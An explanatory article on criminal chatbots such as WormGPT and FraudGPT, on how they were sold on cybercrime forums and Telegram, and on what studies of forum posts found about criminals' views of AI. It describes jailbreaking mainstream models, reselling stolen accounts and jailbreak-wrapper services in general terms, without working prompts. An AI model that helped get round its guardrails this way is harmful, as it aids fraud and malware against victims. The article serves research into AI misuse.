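# What cybercriminal forums say about AI tools such as WormGPT and FraudGPT

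## WormGPT, FraudGPT and the forums that sold them

In the summer of 2023, sellers advertised two chatbots, WormGPT and FraudGPT, to criminals as replacements for ChatGPT that would not refuse to write scam emails or malware. Security companies found the adverts within weeks and warned of a new class of attack, and the technology press repeated the warnings. Both sellers looked for customers on cybercrime forums, message boards where members discuss, buy and sell illegal tools, data and services. Because forum members were the intended buyers, their posts are about as close as an outsider can get to customer reviews, though interpreting them takes some knowledge of how the forums work.

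### How a cybercrime forum works

Most of a forum looks like any other message board. A member opens a thread, others reply, and moderators close or delete what breaks the rules. A sales post is a thread in the market section where the seller lists features and prices, gives a contact (often on the messaging app Telegram) and answers questions in public. Praise, doubts and complaints therefore appear directly below the advert.

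Buyers and sellers don't know each other's names and can't go to court, so the forums have their own substitutes for a contract. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (Jeannot, Marion and colleagues, 2026) describes the ones used on Exploit, a large Russian-language forum, as part of a study of the trade there in crypters (programs that hide malware from antivirus software). Joining cost $200. Each member has a reputation score, the sum of other members' votes for and against them, and some buyers refuse to deal with a seller who has none. A guarantor holds the buyer's money in escrow and rules on any dispute. Moderators also close the threads of sellers they have doubts about and ask for a deposit of between $500 and $1,800 before business can resume.

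Forum members still cheat each other. *The scammers who scam scammers on cybercrime forums*, Wixey's investigation for the security company Sophos at the end of 2022, describes how the forums handle these disputes. A member who feels cheated opens a case in an "arbitration room" and posts chat logs and payment records as proof. A moderator gives the accused a deadline, commonly 24 hours, and can order a refund or ban either side. Members of three forums reported losing about $2.5 million to each other in twelve months, although at least half of the claims were for $600 or less. Some banned cheats paid a new registration fee and came back under another name.

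Cheating is common on these forums, so an accusation of fraud against the seller of an AI tool is not unusual and starts out fairly believable. But a one-line complaint in a sales thread hasn't gone through arbitration, and the person making it may be a rival.

Sophos later searched four forums for talk about AI, in Sophos' *Cybercriminals can’t agree on GPTs*. They differ a good deal:

| Forum | Language | Main trade | Members |
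|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | Russian, with a lot of English in sales threads | Access to company networks that intruders have already broken into; also malware and stolen data | Mostly professional; paid entry |
| XSS | Russian | Much the same as Exploit, plus wider discussion | Experienced; easier to join than Exploit |
| BreachForums | English | Leaked databases and personal data | Less skilled on the whole |
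| Hackforums | English | Hacking tools and services | A reputation for "script kiddies", though some users have had links to well-known malware |

A script kiddie, or "skid", is forum slang for an unskilled user who relies on other people's tools. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) describe skids in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* as the apprentices of the underground, who start out with little idea of how the tools work. The paper also describes how toolmakers came to earn more from selling a service with customer support than from selling the tool alone. A chatbot on monthly subscription suited that market well, and Hackforums was an obvious place to sell one.

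### What might be behind the screen

ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text to write prose or code on request. Its maker, OpenAI, adds guardrails, the training and filters that make the model refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt or method that gets the model to answer anyway. People share jailbreaks on social media and ordinary websites as well as on forums, but OpenAI keeps disabling them, so any one of them may stop working.

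There are several ways to sell a criminal AI tool (any AI product advertised for crime, whatever lies behind it). The most laborious is to start from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer, and perhaps train it further on malware and scam texts. OpenAI then has no control over what it answers. A wrapper, which puts the seller's own name and screen on another company's model, is much cheaper to build. If the seller also applies a jailbreak to each request before passing it on, the product is a jailbreak service, and customers are paying for something they could probably have done themselves. The seller can also take the money and deliver nothing.

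These are hard to tell apart from outside. Sancho and Ciancaglini tried with the products of 2023 and admitted the difficulty in *Hype vs. Reality*, a report for the security company Trend Micro.

### WormGPT

A Hackforums member called "Last" announced WormGPT in March 2023 as a project in development and released it in June. In the launch post, Last offered it as an alternative to ChatGPT for "all sorts of illegal stuff". KrebsOnSecurity (2023), the blog of the journalist Brian Krebs, traced the same account to a data-stealing program that had been on sale since August 2022.

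Sancho and Ciancaglini recorded prices of €100 a month, €550 a year and €5,000 for a private installation. *WormGPT and FraudGPT*, by another security company, LevelBlue, gives a starting price of €60 a month. By mid-July, Last was also advertising in English on Exploit, a Russian forum. This may not have been unusual, since 65% of the posts that Jeannot and colleagues collected from Exploit's crypter trade were in English, though LevelBlue found it strange.

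According to Last, who was selling it, WormGPT ran on GPT-J 6B, an open-weight model from 2021. GPT-J 6B has six billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which was small even for 2021. Last also claimed to have trained WormGPT on a large collection of data with an emphasis on malware, but wouldn't say which data.

Few people outside the forums would have heard of these tools without a blog post published on 13 July 2023 by SlashNext, an email security company. Its author, Daniel Kelley, was a former criminal hacker working with the company. Security Boulevard's *WormGPT* preserves the original wording. Kelley got access to WormGPT and told it to write an email pressuring an account manager into paying a fake invoice. This type of fraud, in which a false message from a boss or supplier persuades staff to send money, is called business email compromise. Kelley found the results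 "unsettling" and the email "remarkably persuasive but also strategically cunning". He concluded that WormGPT resembled ChatGPT without the ethical limits, and that tools like it were a significant threat even in the hands of novices.

Kelley drew a lot from one email. Kelley wrote of tests in the plural but described a single result, without saying how many attempts came before it. Kelley didn't report sending the email to anyone or comparing it with one written by a human fraudster or by ChatGPT, so "persuasive" is one reader's impression. The post also didn't report any test of malware, which was a large part of Last's sales pitch.

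LevelBlue did compare WormGPT with ChatGPT. ChatGPT refused the direct request but, after some rewording, wrote an official-looking email to much the same specification. LevelBlue concluded that the two tools differed little on the samples it had. This test was also small and informal, and LevelBlue had no access to WormGPT, only to screenshots from Last and SlashNext. Still, it suggests that any language model could have produced most of what made Kelley's email striking. The email does show that a working product existed in July 2023 and that it answered an openly criminal request in fluent English.

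SlashNext also sold a product to stop business email compromise, and its post ended with an offer to demonstrate it. That gave the company a reason to pick this fraud and to describe it as frightening, though it doesn't make the finding false.

Most of the press repeated the finding unchanged. Warminsky's *By criminals, for criminals*, a story for the news site The Record, put "remarkably persuasive" in its headline. Other headlines were more sensational, such as PC Gamer's *'ChatGPT's evil twin' WormGPT is devoid of morals*. SiliconANGLE's *Cybercriminals are using custom ‘WormGPT’ for business email compromise attacks* (2023), published the same day as the post, reported that criminals were using WormGPT and "significantly increasing the success rate" of their attacks, though SlashNext hadn't measured the success rate. SiliconANGLE and LevelBlue also made a small error, dating WormGPT to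 2021, the year Kelley had given for GPT-J.

On 8 August KrebsOnSecurity published an interview with Last, who said WormGPT had roughly 200 paying customers. By then a notice on its Telegram channel read "We are uncensored, not blackhat!" ("black hat" is hackers' slang for criminal), and the original Hackforums thread was gone. Last said the service, which had been sold on its lack of guardrails, now blocked requests about murder, drug trafficking, kidnapping, child sexual abuse material, ransomware and financial crime. It would also block requests about business email compromise, Last said, which still went through but mostly produced incomplete answers. As recently as late July, though, Last had told a forum member that WormGPT would almost certainly write malware that most antivirus programs would miss.

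Sophos found a post from early August in which one of WormGPT's developers announced changes to the project, and another from the following day announcing its closure. Sancho and Ciancaglini say sales ended on 8 August, the day Krebs's article came out. The closing post blamed media attention, described WormGPT as "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT", and said anyone could get the same results, or better ones, with a well-known jailbreak.

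The closing post compared results, so it probably wasn't a confession that WormGPT had run on ChatGPT all along. Last had already told Krebs that WormGPT was no different from other uncensored models or a jailbroken ChatGPT, while still maintaining that it ran on GPT-J. Some outsiders were inclined to believe the GPT-J story. Sancho and Ciancaglini thought WormGPT was most likely the only real custom model on Hackforums, and Kelley, in The Daily Beast's *Inside the Underground World of Black Market AI Chatbots*, distinguished it from rivals that were just ChatGPT with a different interface. None of them reported seeing what ran on Last's server. The post did concede that customers had been paying for what they could have had for free, which mattered more to them.

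Some customers were sorry when WormGPT shut down, and others were annoyed. Sophos found a Hackforums customer complaining that their licence had stopped working, and members of Hackforums and XSS who called the whole project a scam. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* reports that Last wiped the channel and gave customers nothing further.

The complaint looks fair in one sense, because somebody who paid €550 in July for a year of access got a few weeks of service. The complaints Sophos quotes don't establish whether WormGPT was ever the product Last described. Kaspersky's *WormGPT mimicking phishing scams surface on the darknet* (2023) also reports websites and adverts that offered criminals fake access to WormGPT, with varying designs, prices and payment methods, so some of the people who felt cheated may never have dealt with Last.

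### FraudGPT

FraudGPT turned up while WormGPT was still in the news. The first report was Netenrich's *FraudGPT*, a blog post by a security company, which Gately (2023), in *Netenrich Tracks Emergence of FraudGPT AI Bot that Accelerates Cyberattacks*, covered on 25 July. Netenrich had seen the bot circulating on Telegram since 22 July. (The company also gave 13 July as the launch date of WormGPT, which was really the date of SlashNext's post.)

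The seller, who used the handle CanadianKingpin12, promised malicious code, undetectable malware, phishing pages, scam letters, help with finding leaks and vulnerabilities, lists of websites where stolen cards are easy to use, and hacking lessons. Netenrich gave the price as $200 a month or $1,700 a year. The advert also listed more than 3,000 confirmed sales and reviews, fifteen times the number of customers that Last claimed for WormGPT. That is hard to believe for a chatbot that had been on sale for a few days, unless the figure included the seller's earlier trade in other goods.

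Netenrich took its evidence of what FraudGPT could do from the seller's promotional material. Its principal threat hunter, John Bambenek, was more cautious than the company's post and told Gately that the existence of such tools didn't mean criminals would adopt them. LevelBlue found monthly prices from $90 to $200, depending on the board, and a demonstration video in which the bot produced a fake bank page and scam text messages. Basan (2023) reported in *New AI Threats Emerge as FraudGPT Creator Unleashes DarkBERT and DarkBART* that Kelley, posing as a buyer, received more promises and another video, this time for a successor product. Sancho and Ciancaglini looked for concrete proof that FraudGPT worked and found only adverts and demos. They guessed that it was a wrapper that sent requests to ChatGPT or Google's Bard through stolen accounts. None of these analysts described typing a request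 into FraudGPT and getting an answer, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for WormGPT, which at least includes Kelley's email.

Buyers could not easily find out more. Some forums had removed the FraudGPT threads because the adverts were so openly about fraud, which Basan gives as the reason the seller dealt with customers on Telegram. According to Netenrich, the seller wanted to avoid dark-web marketplaces, whose operators often disappear with their users' money. Either way, Telegram sales took place away from the forums' moderators and arbitration rooms, although the advert mentioned escrow. DarkOwl's *How Cyber Criminals Exploit AI Large Language Models like ChatGPT* (2023) reports that on 7 August an XSS user was telling others not to buy FraudGPT and offering to prove that it was ineffective. That month, the offers disappeared from the reseller's Telegram channel that Sancho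 and Ciancaglini had been watching.

The name WormGPT remained in use after the product ended. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found sellers advertising a "WormGPT 4" from September 2025.

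## What forum members said, as read by Sophos analysts

The complaints about WormGPT and FraudGPT came from a handful of threads. Sophos read more widely to find out what forum members thought of AI in general, and published the results in November 2023, January 2025 and 2026. Each time, its analysts searched forums for posts about AI and reproduced those they found telling.

### The first reading, in 2023

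For the first report, the analysts looked at Exploit, XSS, BreachForums and Hackforums to learn what members used LLMs for and what they thought of LLMs and products like WormGPT. The analysts did not interview or survey anyone. Sophos called the work exploratory and warned that the opinions it reported might not represent criminals in general.

Sophos found fewer than 100 posts about AI on two of the forums, compared with almost 1,000 about cryptocurrency over a comparable period. It didn't say which two forums, how long the period was, or how it decided that a post was about AI, so the ratio is rough. Many criminals also take payment in cryptocurrency, which gives them more reason to discuss it. Still, the low number of AI posts is hard to reconcile with the "frenzy" of forum activity that some commentators had described.

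Many of the AI posts shared jailbreaks or offered stolen ChatGPT accounts for sale. Experienced criminals might be better than most people at inventing new jailbreaks, but Sophos saw little sign that they were doing so. The analysts also found eight AI tools besides WormGPT and FraudGPT. In its press release, Sophos (2023) said the creators of all ten claimed their products could launch attacks and develop malware. In the report itself, though, Sophos described HackBot as ostensibly for security researchers and found no indication that PrivateGPT had a criminal purpose.

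### Why members doubted the tools

The most general complaint was that ChatGPT was overrated. One prominent member wrote that it "has no intelligence; it knows nothing and understands nothing". An Exploit member insisted that "bots like this" had existed in 2004, a claim Sophos thought was not very well informed.

Others had considered using ChatGPT for malware and weren't impressed. An Exploit member called it "completely useless" for completing malware code, and somebody on Hackforums pointed out that people could just google what they were asking it. Nearly all the AI-written malware that members did share was in Python, and Sophos judged none of it novel or sophisticated.

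Some forum members also questioned whether AI-generated malware could evade detection. An Exploit member suspected that antivirus software would catch AI-generated code more easily than code written by hand. If so, FraudGPT's seller couldn't deliver the promised undetectable malware. A Hackforums member asked whether the seller's promise was accurate and got a sceptical answer. Another asked whether WormGPT could hide the attack tool Cobalt Strike from antivirus programs and got a curt reply.

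Some members also worried that using ChatGPT could get them caught, since anyone who types a criminal plan into it leaves a copy with the company that runs it. One Exploit member wondered whether Microsoft was using people's generated code to improve its antivirus products and would touch ChatGPT only "with heavy gloves". On BreachForums, a member speculated about who would be the first to be "nailed" over their queries, and another suggested that people would end up building small models to run offline. These fears were reasonable, but in the clearest exposure that Sophos found, an XSS user revealed their own identity. While showing off a malware scheme devised with ChatGPT, the user posted screenshots that included their full name and what looked like a photograph of their face.

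Members also suspected that they would be paying for just a prompt. In July 2023, a seller announced XXXGPT on XSS for $90 a month, promising "no censorship or restrictions". The advertising poster misspelled the name of Google's chatbot Bard. One member asked what was for sale and whether it was just a jailbreak. Another tried the demo and couldn't get it to write malware. That complaint deserves more weight than most because its author had used the tool, although the paid version may have behaved differently.

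Evil-GPT got a friendlier reception. Its seller advertised it on BreachForums that August as a $10 alternative to WormGPT, with a single screenshot. A favourable reviewer admitted that it was inaccurate on criminal questions and no good for complex malware, but thought it could be worth having "to play around". At that price, buyers seem to have expected a toy, and they put up with faults they might not have accepted at $90 a month.

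XSS members could also try a chatbot for free. The forum's administrator had set up XSSBot, which used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer questions posted in its own section. The rules limited it to the forum's usual topics and ten answers per thread. Members were enthusiastic, but XSSBot kept its guardrails. It wouldn't explain how to write malware, and it advised a member who wanted a password-guessing tool to study ethical hacking instead. Somebody tried to jailbreak it and failed. Another member had it write an advert for their freelance work and then deleted the request, probably to hide where the text came from, but couldn't get the bot to delete its answer. The episode is minor, but it is better evidence than most of what Sophos collected because the refusals appeared in public threads and didn't have to be taken on a poster's word.

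### Who speculated and who experimented

Sophos noticed that attitudes varied with skill. On Exploit, where most members are professionals, people opened threads to share ideas and ask what might become possible, such as imitating voices for fraud. The analysts saw little sign of anyone on Exploit or XSS trying to generate malware. Members of Hackforums and BreachForums, by contrast, had few long-range ideas but posted scripts, keyloggers (programs that record what a victim types) and programs for stealing passwords.

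Many of these experimenters were script kiddies. One asked how to use ChatGPT to hack anyone. Another couldn't get past its guardrails and planned to build up to malware "with baby steps", beginning with a script that saved an IP address to a text file. Beginners also struggled to understand errors in the generated code.

Sophos suggested that skilled members thought the technology was immature and considered what it might do later, while unskilled members tried to make it work as it was. That is plausible, though a professional with a working AI tool would also have good reason not to post it. The split had exceptions. An Exploit user shared an attack script for guessing remote-login passwords, and the XSS user with the revealing screenshots was not being cautious.

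Some members on each of these forums disagreed with the sceptics. Some were keen to try or buy the new products, and early adopters included both competent users and beginners. An Exploit member noted how quickly ChatGPT improved with each version and expected one without "brakes and censorship" to be more fun. An XSS member complained about accuracy but still saw a "lot of potential".

Most of the uses that seemed to work were mundane. Hackforums members used ChatGPT to do routine coding, generate test data and convert code between programming languages, and sometimes had to fix the results by hand. One member recommended it over Google Translate for targeting victims in other countries. Another claimed to have used it to write fraudulent smart contracts, which are programs that carry out cryptocurrency deals automatically. Sophos had seen AI-written text in romance scams it investigated,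 so deception was the only criminal use for which it had evidence from outside the forums.

On the day it published these findings, Sophos also published an experiment in which its researchers used GPT-4 and other AI tools to build a fake shop that stole logins and card details. They could then produce hundreds of similar sites within minutes. The researchers thought their system was more advanced than anything criminals were using. The forum members' low opinion of AI therefore reflects what they had managed to do with it more than what was possible.

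### A small shift by January 2025

Sophos repeated the exercise just over a year later in *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)*. On one large Russian-language forum, the analysts counted fewer than 150 posts about LLMs in a year, compared with more than 1,000 about cryptocurrency and over 600 threads selling access to company networks. A second Russian-language forum had opened an AI section in 2019, but it had fewer than 300 threads. An English-language forum for leaked data had more, mostly jailbreaks, tutorials and stolen accounts. Sophos didn't name these forums or the two it counted in 2023, so the change from under 100 posts to under 150 isn't good evidence of growth.

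New criminal AI tools were appearing more slowly. The analysts found only three they hadn't seen before, and none made much of an impression. Forum staff reported that the link to Ev1L-AI didn't work. NanoGPT was unfinished and, going by its description, used the same family of model that Last had claimed for WormGPT. HackerGPT was a free security-testing tool that one member dismissed as "No different with normal chatgpt".

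A few members had started using AI for repetitive work. In the press release of 28 January, Sophos (2025) called this a "slight but noteworthy shift". One developer had built OpenAI's model into Bluepony, a program for sending bulk email, so that it could also write the messages. Someone else advertised a spamming service that used ChatGPT. A member who used AI to research targets from public information said it was "just an assistant that helps save time" and that everything it produced needed double-checking.

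More ambitious plans still produced nothing. In one thread, a forum member promised the world's first autonomous AI system for controlling hacked computers, then admitted that it was "a product of my imagination". Sophos found no evidence that anyone was using AI to develop new malware or exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw).

Members had started to mock each other for using AI. One replied to a long post on AI malware with a screenshot from an AI detector and the word "Embarrassing". A well-known member accused another of misleading beginners with ChatGPT code that didn't work. Buyers in an arbitration case complained that the seller's defence was also AI-written. Hughes and colleagues offer a reason for this hostility. Technical skill determines a hacker's standing among other hackers, so the researchers expected AI both to attract members of the underground and to threaten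 the established order.

A member who felt isolated by a life of crime admitted talking to GPT-4 every day for almost two years. Another member warned that this was bad for operational security, and the first agreed that it was "opsec suicide".

### Fear for their jobs by 2026

Sophos' *AI in the underground* calls AI a "prominent topic". This sounds like a big change from 2023, but the report gives no count to support it. A different group at Sophos, the Counter Threat Unit, wrote the report and drew on Telegram channels as well as forums. Interest may well have risen a great deal, but the three reports can't show by how much.

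Sellers on the forums offered API keys (codes that let a program use a company's model) for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. From January 2026, the analysts saw more adverts seeking people to use AI on others' behalf, including prompt engineers, who specialise in wording requests to a model. Other sellers offered voice bots for telephone fraud and fake personas for romance scams. Sophos still thought that only a limited number of criminals used AI for this kind of deception.

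Some members now feared that AI would take their work, especially services done by hand, such as writing malware and scripts. Palmer (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* that one member complained that malware developers would lose money and their products would get worse as they handed the coding over to AI. Others told their colleagues to rely on their own skills.

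The argument intensified in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release publicly because it could find and combine software vulnerabilities. Established members joined in. Some thought company executives were "overreacting", as Palmer reports, while many others speculated about what such models could do.

By this time the flat dismissals of 2023 had become less common, since few people worry about losing their jobs to something they consider useless. The complaint about bad code lasted much longer. It was still common in 163 forum threads from the first seven months of 2025, which Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) analysed independently of Sophos in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*. One member argued that good malware still required advanced knowledge, then wondered whether this was just an attempt "to protect my job".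 Some of the scepticism may well have had that motive.

Fear of exposure also persisted into 2025. A member quoted by Dupont and colleagues advised others to treat every new chat with an AI as a summons to the police station. The 2026 Sophos report doesn't discuss the subject, which is weak evidence that members had stopped worrying about it. Neither of Sophos's later reports mentions the idea that AI-generated code is easier to detect, and by 2026 a forum administrator was claiming the opposite, that Claude Code had helped make a program better at evading antivirus software.

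In 2025, buyers were still wary of paying for a disguised ChatGPT. The API sellers of 2026 avoided this problem by naming the mainstream models they were reselling.

### What reading threads can't establish

Sophos's method is good for finding out which reasons members give, but not how many members share them. The analysts chose which posts to reproduce, and a memorable insult is more likely to be quoted than an indifferent comment. They also saw only the members who post. Palmer notes that the loudest supporters and opponents led the debate in 2026, while others may have been testing the tools without telling anyone.

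Some of those who do post may not be criminals. Dupont and colleagues point out that police and security companies keep undercover accounts on these forums and have to contribute regularly to remain credible, so an unknown number of the opinions are theirs. Real offenders have reason to keep their most valuable knowledge to themselves, so the forums probably look less capable than their best members are, though nobody can say by how much.

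Members' boasts are also hard to judge. In 2023 a Hackforums member claimed to have used AI to make a keylogger that no antivirus engine on the scanning site VirusTotal had flagged. Sophos reproduced the post but did not report testing the program. The Counter Threat Unit said it had not validated the tools in its 2026 report. It did notice that the administrator's announcement about the program Claude Code had supposedly improved was almost identical to a post that had appeared on X the day before under another name.

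## Counts and samples from large collections of forum posts

Some companies and universities hold collections of forum posts too large for anyone to read. Researchers can search them for a product's name and count the results, or closely read a sample. Both methods depend less than Sophos's did on which posts an analyst found memorable. But the results seem to conflict on whether forum members talked about criminal AI tools more or less over time.

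### Counts of mentions

KELA's *2025 AI Threat Report* (2025) contains the most widely repeated numbers. KELA is a threat intelligence company, which monitors criminal forums and channels and sells what it learns to defenders. It announced that mentions of malicious AI tools rose 200% in 2024, meaning they tripled, and that discussions of jailbreaking rose 52%.

KELA reported that mentions of tools "such as WormGPT" rose 219%, from 1,632 in 2023 to 5,214 in 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *Dark Web Mentions of Malicious AI Tools Spike 200%* gives the increase as 200% in its headline and 219% in its text. Jailbreak mentions rose from 2,747 to 4,167.

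It is less clear what KELA counted as a mention. *AI Jailbreaking Interest Surged 50% in 2024* (Kishon, 2025), a post on KELA's site, names WormGPT, WolfGPT, DarkGPT and FraudGPT "and others". For jailbreaking, KELA searched for the word "jailbreak" combined with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Google called its chatbot Bard until early 2024, so the search would have missed most talk of jailbreaking it in 2023 and picked it up in 2024.

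The count of tool mentions has a bigger problem of the same kind. WormGPT went on sale in June 2023 and FraudGPT in July, so KELA was comparing about half a year of these products with a full year. If nearly all the 2023 mentions date from July onwards, the monthly average rose by roughly 60%, from about 270 to about 435, which is far less than the threefold rise in the yearly totals. KELA also gives no figure for how much its collection grew, and a company that adds new channels will find more mentions of almost anything.

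A search for "WormGPT" counts warnings as well as adverts, so a mention doesn't necessarily mean approval. One of KELA's examples is a post in which the ransomware group Kill Security accused WormGPT sellers of running a scam, mocked one as unskilled and leaked the prompt behind the $200 product for free.

In June 2026, Halcyon, a company that sells protection against ransomware, reported that posts mentioning AI-powered crime tools rose from 38 in December to 1,486 in February, an increase of more than 3,810%. Cynthia Kaiser, who leads Halcyon's ransomware research, presented the figures in a conference talk covered by Muncaster (2026) in *Infosecurity Europe*.

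Halcyon's base figure was only 38 posts in a month across 77 Telegram channels, 20 forums and five markets, or about one post for every three sites or channels. A few busy sellers could multiply that number, especially as Kaiser described Telegram bots that handle sales and notifications automatically. Muncaster's story doesn't include a count for January or for any month after February, or Halcyon's criteria for which posts qualified. CSO Online (2026) calls them "AI utility posts", which could mean adverts only. Kaiser also said that most of the offers were for jailbroken or stolen AI services, starting at 10 cents for a stolen ChatGPT account. Much of the surge may therefore have been resale of mainstream models.

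Flashpoint, another threat intelligence company, found a 1,500% increase in "illicit AI discussions," according to TechRadar. The increases these firms report range from 52% to 3,810%, so they can't all be measuring the same thing.

In Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, the criminologist Benoît Dupont suggested a better measure, the share of malicious products on sale whose sellers claim to use AI. This share wouldn't rise just because a company was watching more channels. But it would still measure marketing, since Dupont expects sellers to advertise AI for the competitive advantage.

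### The CrimeBB archive

Hughes and colleagues used CrimeBB, an archive of more than 100 million posts that the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre has gathered from underground forums and chat channels. Other academics can access it under licence, so they could check the results, which is rarely possible with a security company's data.

The researchers searched for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model", and kept the whole thread if any post matched. They dropped everything from before November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, which left 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025, or around 2,600 a month. This is a broad definition of AI-related, because people also use words like "model" and "prompt" when discussing other things.

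They chose 3,203 of these threads for close reading, in three ways:

- They drew 300 at random, spread across forums and over time.
- They drew another 300 from across the topics that a program had found by grouping similar threads.
- They had a language model on their own computers pick out threads about "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI write it. This produced the other 2,603.

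About a fifth of the threads the language model picked were irrelevant, and when it had to sort threads by theme, it almost always chose the wrong one. Its picks made up four-fifths of the sample. Hughes and colleagues warn that these threads alone would have given a "wholly misleading" picture, because the random samples turned up uses of AI that were more common but that the model had missed. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions, so the findings depend on the researchers' judgement rather than the model's choices. Phrases like "most of the discussion" are not based on a count.

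WormGPT never appeared in more than 25 threads at a time. ChatGPT came up more than any other product the researchers searched for. None of the 11 AI topics that the grouping program found passed 100 threads in a month, but the program was bad at placing threads and left 43.7% of those on six boards devoted to AI ungrouped.

When members did discuss criminal AI tools, they mostly asked how to get free access, speculated about the future of hacking, or complained that the tools couldn't produce usable code without a lot of expert help. Some were excited that a chatbot would talk about crime, but the chats they posted were mostly very general. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had used these tools successfully, either to learn or to build anything that worked. They compare the interest in the tools to newcomers' habit of buying trivial hacking services as a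 way of joining in with hacker culture. That would explain why WormGPT was famous on the forums even though members had achieved little with it.

Jailbreaking mainstream models went better at first, but after late 2024 members complained that methods were hard to find and usually stopped working within days or a week. Many turned to jailbreaking open-weight models, where a jailbreak keeps working because a downloaded model doesn't change. But these models were slower and generally much worse. The researchers concluded that guardrails hold back novices, even though people can get around them. This seems right for ordinary forum members, but the posts are weaker evidence about skilled members, who may keep a reliable jailbreak to themselves.

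Some members made money with AI, though seldom from hacking. They swapped detailed methods for filling websites with generated articles to earn advertising money, selling generated e-books, and running fake personas in romance scams. Returns were often low, and the work still took a lot of human effort. Most of those who said AI saved them time on coding could already program, and many of their examples came from legitimate jobs or hobbies.

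The researchers later extended the collection to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads. It had taken three years to reach its earlier size and then grew by almost 80% in seven months, although some of the added threads may be older ones that the archive acquired late. From January, many members took up Claude for vibe coding. They used it overwhelmingly for the generic programming that an illegal business needs, and beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. This gives Halcyon's figure some independent support, since the forums did change that winter, though probably not by a factor of 39.

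### A smaller sample from more selective forums

Dupont and colleagues took their data from Flare, a threat intelligence company that employs one of them and was collecting from 170 forums. They queried its search tool about how people discussed AI and its malicious uses, and got 12,707 threads from January to July 2025. After reviewing AI-written summaries of these, they kept 163 (just over 1%), from 21 forums.

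The researchers left out threads about sexual images, automated cryptocurrency investment and long lists of free AI tools. They had reasons for each exclusion. For example, they suspected that the investment threads were mostly scammers looking for gullible criminals. But the exclusions also removed some of the low-level money-making schemes for which Hughes and colleagues found AI best suited, so the remaining threads may understate how much use members were getting from it.

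What the sample adds is access to more selective forums. CrimeBB's forums are open to anyone who wants to join, while Dupont and colleagues took nearly half of their threads from XSS and Exploit. They rated 32% of the conversations as technically expert and 40% as showing no knowledge beyond ordinary chatbot use. They then labelled what people were talking about:

| Theme | Share of labels | Largest component |
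|---|---|---|
| Misusing mainstream AI | 24.4% | Jailbreaking (12.8%) |
| The market for criminal AI tools | 22.8% | Specific commercial products (16.4%) |
| Concerns about AI | 17.6% | Scepticism about its value (8.8%) |
| New criminal uses | 15.2% | No subdivision |
| Curiosity | 12.0% | Curiosity about criminal uses or tools (8.8%) |
| Learning | 8.0% | Tutorials (5.6%) |

These percentages are less precise than they look. Every one is a multiple of 0.4%, which suggests that the researchers applied 250 labels in all. If so, the top two themes differ by only four labels, and fears about getting caught account for eight.

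The researchers found 27 criminal AI products across 50 threads. WormGPT had the most mentions, with 13, even though its developer had shut it down in August 2023. FraudGPT had nine and DarkGPT eight, while 21 of the 27 products came up only once or twice. Some members couldn't tell whether the products they had heard of were real. One XSS member had seen news about GhostGPT everywhere but couldn't find the original, and asked whether it existed. Another wanted DarkGPT but had heard that the versions on Google were all scams, and got the reply that it sounded like marketing "to attract newbies".

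In May 2025, a member of Dread, a dark-web forum, warned people to avoid "scams" like FraudGPT, MalGPT and WormGPT. The member added that the original WormGPT had been real but had only passed requests to ChatGPT with a jailbreak. That claim contradicts Last's account, and the member gave no proof. On Exploit, a member objected to an expensive AI calling tool because buyers couldn't inspect its code. This member argued that the seller could have hidden a backdoor in it and be collecting every login that customers stole.

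Members also worried that a criminal AI service might be a trap, and they generally agreed that OpenAI and Anthropic were cooperating with the police. These fears are about who runs the service and who can read the requests, so a more capable model wouldn't settle them.

### Why one count rose while another fell

KELA counted more than three times as many mentions of criminal AI tools in 2024 as in 2023. Hughes and colleagues report that discussion of such tools had been declining since early 2024. Both could be right, since the total for 2024 could be higher than for 2023 even if discussion declined during the year.

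KELA's use of yearly totals explains only part of the difference. Mentions covered only about half of 2023, so the 2024 total could be higher even if interest fell for most of that year. But to average 435 a month in 2024 while falling steadily, mentions would have had to start at around 700 in January and end below 200. The average for late 2023 was about 270, so this would have required a large jump around New Year. That could have happened, but KELA's monthly figures would be needed to check.

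Telegram probably matters more. KELA's platform covers Telegram channels as well as forums, according to SiliconANGLE's *Malicious AI tool mentions surge 200% across dark web channels in 2024* (2025). The CrimeBB study sampled forums. Flashpoint finds that AI services for criminals are overwhelmingly concentrated on open-source infrastructure and messaging platforms like Telegram, where sellers post adverts at a rate it likens to spam. If sellers moved to Telegram and kept reposting there, as FraudGPT's seller had begun to do in 2023, KELA's count would rise while forum posts declined.

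It is unclear whether the 200% rise KELA reports includes Telegram. KELA describes it as a rise in "cybercrime forums", which would exclude Telegram if taken literally. But the label beside the figures refers to KELA's whole "data lake", and Kishon writes of "cybercrime communities", so KELA may be using "forums" loosely. KELA could clear this up by splitting the count by source.

The two studies also used different units: KELA counted mentions, and the CrimeBB study counted threads. Dupont and colleagues' 163 threads contained 2,264 messages, about 14 each, so one long argument over WormGPT might include a dozen mentions. Fewer, longer threads could raise KELA's number and lower the CrimeBB number, but there is no evidence that threads got longer.

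Mentions can also come from news coverage, warnings and reposts of old material. The XSS member's question about GhostGPT came from news coverage, and the Dread warning would add a mention for each of the three products it told people to avoid. Hughes and colleagues quote what is recognisably WormGPT's closing statement, from August 2023, but date the post to the second quarter of 2024. If that date is correct, somebody was still reposting the statement many months later. Posts like these appear on forums as well as on Telegram, so they can't explain the gap by themselves, but they make the rise in mentions that KELA reported a poor measure of demand.

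A falling count is also hard to interpret. In the CrimeBB data, talk about automating articles with AI peaked early and then declined steadily. Hughes and colleagues think this may be because the methods worked and people had less to ask. They attribute the decline in talk about criminal AI tools to something closer to disappointment. The counts alone fit either explanation, but forum members complained about the criminal tools and reported almost no successes, which favours disappointment in their case.

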